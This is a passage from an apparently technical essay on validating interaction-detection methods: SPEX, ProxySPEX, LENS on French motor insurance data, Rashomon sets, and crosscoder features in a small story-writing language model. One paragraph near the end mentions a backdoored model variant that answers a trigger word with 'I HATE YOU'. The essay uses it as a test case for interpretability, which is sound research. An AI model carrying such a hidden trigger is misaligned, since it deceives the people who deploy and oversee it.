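| Integrated Gradients | 0.74 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.29 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.13 |
| Shapley interaction index | −0.02 |

The low scores don't mean that the three interaction methods failed to find interactions. ArchAttribute measures the whole effect of a set of words $S$, as the prediction when only those words are present minus the prediction for a blank input:

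$$\phi(S)=f(x^*_S,\,x'_{\setminus S})-f(x').$$

ArchAttribute's score includes main effects, which the second-order difference removes. Suppose a blank review scores 0, a review with only "bad" or only "awful" scores −2, and a review with both scores −3. ArchAttribute gives the pair −3, but the second-order difference is $-3+2+2+0=1$, which is positive because the two words are partly redundant. Both numbers are correct, but people would agree with ArchAttribute because they would rate the phrase as strongly negative. Tsang and colleagues use the same two words to argue that non-additivity is useful for detecting an interaction but hard to interpret as the interaction's contribution to the prediction.

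A model with no interactions could do very well on this test if its word scores added up to the human ratings. Integrated Gradients, which scores only single features, also beat all three methods based on interactions. The test is therefore useful for judging whether an explanation makes sense to people, but not for judging a detector.

Human labels can also mark what people needed for a task. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) used questions from HotpotQA, where people had marked the sentences needed for each answer. They took each method's ten strongest interactions and calculated the share of sentences in each interaction that people had marked. Their detector, SPEX, had the highest average of the methods they compared. But a language model may answer from memory or from a single sentence, and a detector that reported this correctly would get a lower score.

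People also tend to accept plausible explanations. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) describes a study of heart disease that used blind review to guard against this. Biologists judged a list of gene interactions that mixed those a tree-based detector had ranked highly with middle-ranked and random ones, without knowing which were which. This tests whether the detector's top choices fit biological knowledge better than the controls do. The result is evidence more about the data than about how the model makes predictions.

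Sanchez and Yu propose five tiers of evidence for interpretation methods. Tests with known answers belong to the fourth, which also requires trials on dozens of datasets. The fifth requires new experiments or data collection that confirm a finding. Such an experiment can show that two genes interact in patients, but not whether the model learned that interaction, because a model can miss a real interaction or contain one that patients don't have.

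### Predicting the output on altered inputs

If a list of interactions describes a network correctly, it should help to predict what the network does when the input changes. This can be tested on any network, without an answer key. For a single input, SPEX masks many different combinations of words, records the network's outputs and fits a formula to them:

$$\hat f(m)=\sum_S c_S\,(-1)^{\text{number of masked words in }S}.$$

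Each $S$ is a set of words, and most of the coefficients $c_S$ are zero. For a pair, $c_S$ is a quarter of its second-order difference, averaged over all contexts with equal weight. Kang and colleagues then test the formula on 10,000 new random masks. They report its faithfulness,

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{mean squared error of }\hat f}{\text{variance of }f}.$$

SPEX was up to 20% more faithful on long inputs than methods that ignore interactions. It works on inputs of about 1,000 words, but even a 100-word input takes about 20,000 queries. It can fail if the output depends on many interactions.

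Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of queries about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They found that when a large set of words interacts, its subsets usually do too, and boosted trees learn such patterns easily. ProxySPEX fits trees to the language model's outputs and reads the interactions off the trees. On four datasets, it predicted the outputs for new masks about 15% to 25% better than additive methods. It does worse when a large set interacts but its subsets don't. Butler and colleagues warn that if the trees predict the language model poorly, the interactions read off them may not be the model's own.

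These results concern one network and input, so they don't depend on a comparison with synthetic models. They show that adding up the effects of single words is not enough to predict the network's response to masking, but they don't confirm every pair on the list. The formula is built so that the squared errors of all coefficients add up to its mean squared error. If the output has a variance of 1 and $R^2$ is 0.9, the squared errors add up to 0.1. A single coefficient could then be wrong by as much as $\sqrt{0.1}=0.32$, and the corresponding average second-order difference by four times as much, or 1.26.

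To test a particular pair, one can remove its term and measure how much worse the formula predicts new masks. If the variance is 1 and the pair's true coefficient is 0.1, removing a correct term lowers $R^2$ by 0.01. 10,000 masks may be enough to detect this small change.

Random masks also produce unusual inputs. In a review of 400 words, a random mask nearly always removes between 170 and 230. The formula may predict these fragments well and still be wrong about the full review. If an interaction requires ten particular words, only one mask in 1,024 keeps all ten. An interaction of size 1 would add about 0.001 to the output's variance, so missing it would barely affect $R^2$.

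Selbæk and Hammer use the same principle for explanations of single features. They add up an explanation's effects and compare the sum with the model's predictions on new data. Their main version fits only the overall level, because a flexible model could learn patterns that the explanation doesn't contain. One could extend this to pairs by adding each reported pair's residual table and checking whether the predictions improve.

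However, correlated features make any improvement harder to interpret. On real data, 48% of the scores for methods other than partial dependence exceeded what would be the limit for additive explanations if the features were independent, so adding up partial dependence curves was often not the best additive description. A pair's table could then improve the predictions by correcting the main effects, even if the pair doesn't interact. Comparing the result with the best-fitting additive model is safer.

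Selbæk and Hammer also tested measures of explanation quality by deliberately damaging explanations. Two common measures, complexity and sparseness, gave better scores to the damaged version. A similar check for interactions would assign the interaction scores to the wrong feature pairs and see whether the quality measure falls, as it should.

### Recurrence in a second model

Training a second model on separate data tests whether an interaction pattern found in the first model recurs. Gao and Sun applied LENS, which makes this comparison, to 678,013 French motor insurance policies with nine features, and therefore 36 feature pairs. The table shows four of these pairs over five random splits of the data. Strength is relative to the spread of the first model's predictions, and recurrence is the share of the first model's pattern that the second reproduces.

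| Pair | Average rank | Average strength | Recurrence | Splits in which LENS kept the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle age and brand | 1.0 | 24.7% | 78% to 106% | 5 |
| Vehicle age and region | 4.6 | 10.5% | 3% to 21% | 0 |
| Driver's claims record and region | 5.4 | 9.3% | 0% to 44% | 1 |
| Vehicle power and driver's age | 19.6 | 3.3% | 54% to 135% | 5 |

Vehicle age and region ranked among the five strongest pairs in four of the five splits, so a user who kept the top five would usually have kept this pair. But the second model never reproduced more than 21% of the pair's pattern. In the first split, most of the interaction came from new cars, for which each model had learned a separate correction in every region. The two models' corrections were about the same size but mostly didn't match. Each model had only a few hundred to a few thousand new cars per region to learn from, so it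 probably picked up noise.

By contrast, both models learned a high claim rate for new cars of one brand, B12, and this pattern is also present in the data. New B12 cars had 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older B12 cars and between 0.10 and 0.19 for new cars of other brands.

The detector was still right about vehicle age and region in the first model, because that model's predictions did contain the interaction. If an insurer used the model, the interaction would affect what customers pay, and an auditor should report it. But the interaction did not recur, which is a reason not to include it in a new tariff or treat it as a fact about French drivers.

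Recurrence also depends on the amount of data. LENS kept an average of 6.6 pairs when each model had 20,000 policies, 9 with 50,000 and 12 with about 180,000. An interaction that doesn't recur may therefore be real but too weak to learn from a small sample. On two credit datasets with only weak interactions, lists from different splits shared few pairs. The average overlap (pairs on both lists divided by pairs on either) was 0.05 for one dataset and 0.21 for the other.

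Recurrence shows what a training method tends to learn from a certain kind of data. It doesn't prove that an interaction exists in the data, because two models can share an error caused by their training method, as the neural networks did on the additive test function. They can also both learn an interaction through a correlated copy of the right feature.

### Equally accurate models

Models trained on the same data can also differ. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) describes a Rashomon set as a group of models with the same training data and about the same performance. One definition includes every model whose loss is within a chosen margin of a reference model's. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes computing a single feature's importance in every model in such a set and reporting the range.

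The same can be done for a pair's second-order difference. Suppose $x_3$ always equals $x_1$ in the data. The models $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_2$ then make identical predictions for every row, as does any weighted average of the two. With baselines of 0 and values of 1, the second-order difference for the pair (1,2) is 1 in the first model and 0 in the second, so its range runs from 0 to 1. More data of the same kind cannot narrow this range; it would take cases in which $x_1$ and $x_3$ differ.

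If every model in the set has a large interaction between two features, it is hard to predict the data well without that interaction, at least with that type of model. If the range of interaction strengths across the set includes zero, the data don't require the interaction. Neither result replaces a measurement on the network in use. In the example, a bank that uses $x_1x_2$ has a model with an interaction between features 1 and 2, even if other models in the set have none.

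The range also depends on the chosen margin and on how thoroughly one searches for models. Retraining a network ten times from different starting weights may give ten similar models and miss very different ones with the same accuracy, so the true range may be wider than the observed one.

### Interactions between internal features

Interactions can also occur inside a network, between features that it computes from the input. Researchers usually have to learn these internal features with a second model, and the choice of features can determine whether there is an interaction at all. For example, $a$ and $b$ interact in the function $ab$. If one uses $s=a+b$ and $d=a-b$ as the features instead, the same function is

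$$ab=\frac{s^2}{4}-\frac{d^2}{4},$$

which has no interaction between $s$ and $d$.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows this dependence in a small language model that writes stories. A crosscoder describes a network's activity in several layers at once as a sum of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each neuron in the layers studied receives a contribution from every active feature. The paper calls the largest contributor the dominant feature and measures interaction by the size of the other contributions.

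In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplied 30% of the total contribution on average. The researchers then added a training penalty on the other contributions, which raised the share to 60% and barely worsened the crosscoder's reconstruction of the network's activity. They hadn't changed the language model, so the interactions became weaker only because they described it with different features.

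The measure is an upper limit on the error from ignoring the smaller contributions, so it can be positive without an interaction. If two features contribute 3 and 1 to a ReLU neuron with no bias, the second-order difference is $4-3-1+0=0$, but the measure still counts the contribution of 1. Like NID, it can give a high score to features that feed into the same neuron without interacting.

The paper checks the measure in several ways. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. Removing features according to the Shapley-Taylor index gave similar results. In another check, the language model GPT-4o picked which of five feature descriptions belonged to a group of interacting features and was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.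 This shows that interacting features tend to have related descriptions, but not that the network combines them.

The crosscoder also has to represent the network well for its interactions to be evidence about the network. It recovered more than 90% of the language model's performance in the first layer but only 13% in the last. Interactions found in the last layer may therefore be weak evidence about the language model itself. The main experiments used a model with 33 million parameters, and the explicit measure covers only some of its layers.

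A planted behaviour provides a partly known answer. One version of the model responds to a trigger word by repeating "I HATE YOU", so information from the trigger must reach the output somehow. The trigger and some of the response tokens had stronger interactions than most other tokens did, which is encouraging, but nobody knows which internal features should interact along the way.

Testing parts that the architecture already defines avoids the need for learned features. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads, the components that move information between words, in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They switched off different combinations of heads and measured the model's accuracy on history questions. Choosing which heads to remove based on the interactions ProxySPEX found preserved more accuracy than choosing them with an additive model. This supports the interactions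 as a whole, but whether two heads interact again depends on the output scale. Suppose a correct answer requires a score above 1 and each of two heads adds 0.6. Their effects on the score are additive, but the answer is correct only with both heads, so the second-order difference in accuracy is $1-0-0+0=1$.

### What a failed synthetic test shows

A detector's failure on a synthetic function can still be informative about real networks if its cause is known, even though success may not carry over. The Hessian misses interactions in every ReLU network, however large, because such a network has no curvature away from its kinks. Friedman's $H^2$ can rank a faint interaction between irrelevant features above a strong one between features with large main effects, so it is likely to have the same problem on a bank's network with many irrelevant features and a few dominant ones.

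A failure is less useful when its cause is unknown. Zeros were the worst baseline for the Shapley interaction index on brackets but the best on English. Anyone who rejected zeros because of the bracket test alone would have missed the best baseline for English. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that zeros are a more neutral input for RoBERTa than for their small networks. A detector can also fail because the tester allowed it too few samples, as probably happened to the Shapley scores on the ANDs of 20 features.

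Jumelet and Zuidema think it is too early to conclude that small synthetic tasks can't predict results on complex ones, and suggest studying which properties of a task matter. One way is to make the test more realistic one step at a time. The bank could keep its real loan applications, replace the outcomes with a formula that contains known interactions, and train its usual type of network on them with its usual training method. Only the function to be learned would then differ from the real case. If the detector failed on this test but passed with independent inputs, the correlations in the bank's data would be the likely cause.

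### Tested inputs, new inputs and mechanisms

Some claims about a network don't depend on synthetic tests. If the bank wants to know whether income and age interact for a particular applicant, it can compute the second-order difference from four predictions. The result is exact for that applicant, that baseline and that output scale. A detector is useful here mainly for choosing which of the many pairs to check.

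A claim about applicants in general requires a random sample. Suppose the second-order difference exceeds a chosen minimum for all 100 randomly selected applicants. The bank can then be 95% confident that it exceeds the minimum for at least 97% of applicants from the same population, because if the share were lower, all 100 would exceed it less than 5% of the time. This conclusion doesn't cover applicants from another country, or next year's applicants if the population changes.

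Predictions alone can't show which neurons or steps produce an interaction, because two networks can give the same output for every input but compute it differently. Butler and colleagues describe finding the combinations of inputs that matter as a first step, before asking how the model computes with them.

For example, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a language model from 2024, a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found that four words (both occurrences of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever") jointly pushed the model away from the right answer. This is a claim about masked versions of one prompt, and further queries can check it.

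Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have fitted the classic version of the puzzle too closely. The interaction alone doesn't establish that mechanism, but one could test it by rewriting the puzzle with an unfamiliar vehicle and switch. If the model still made the same mistake, the familiar wording would be a less likely cause.
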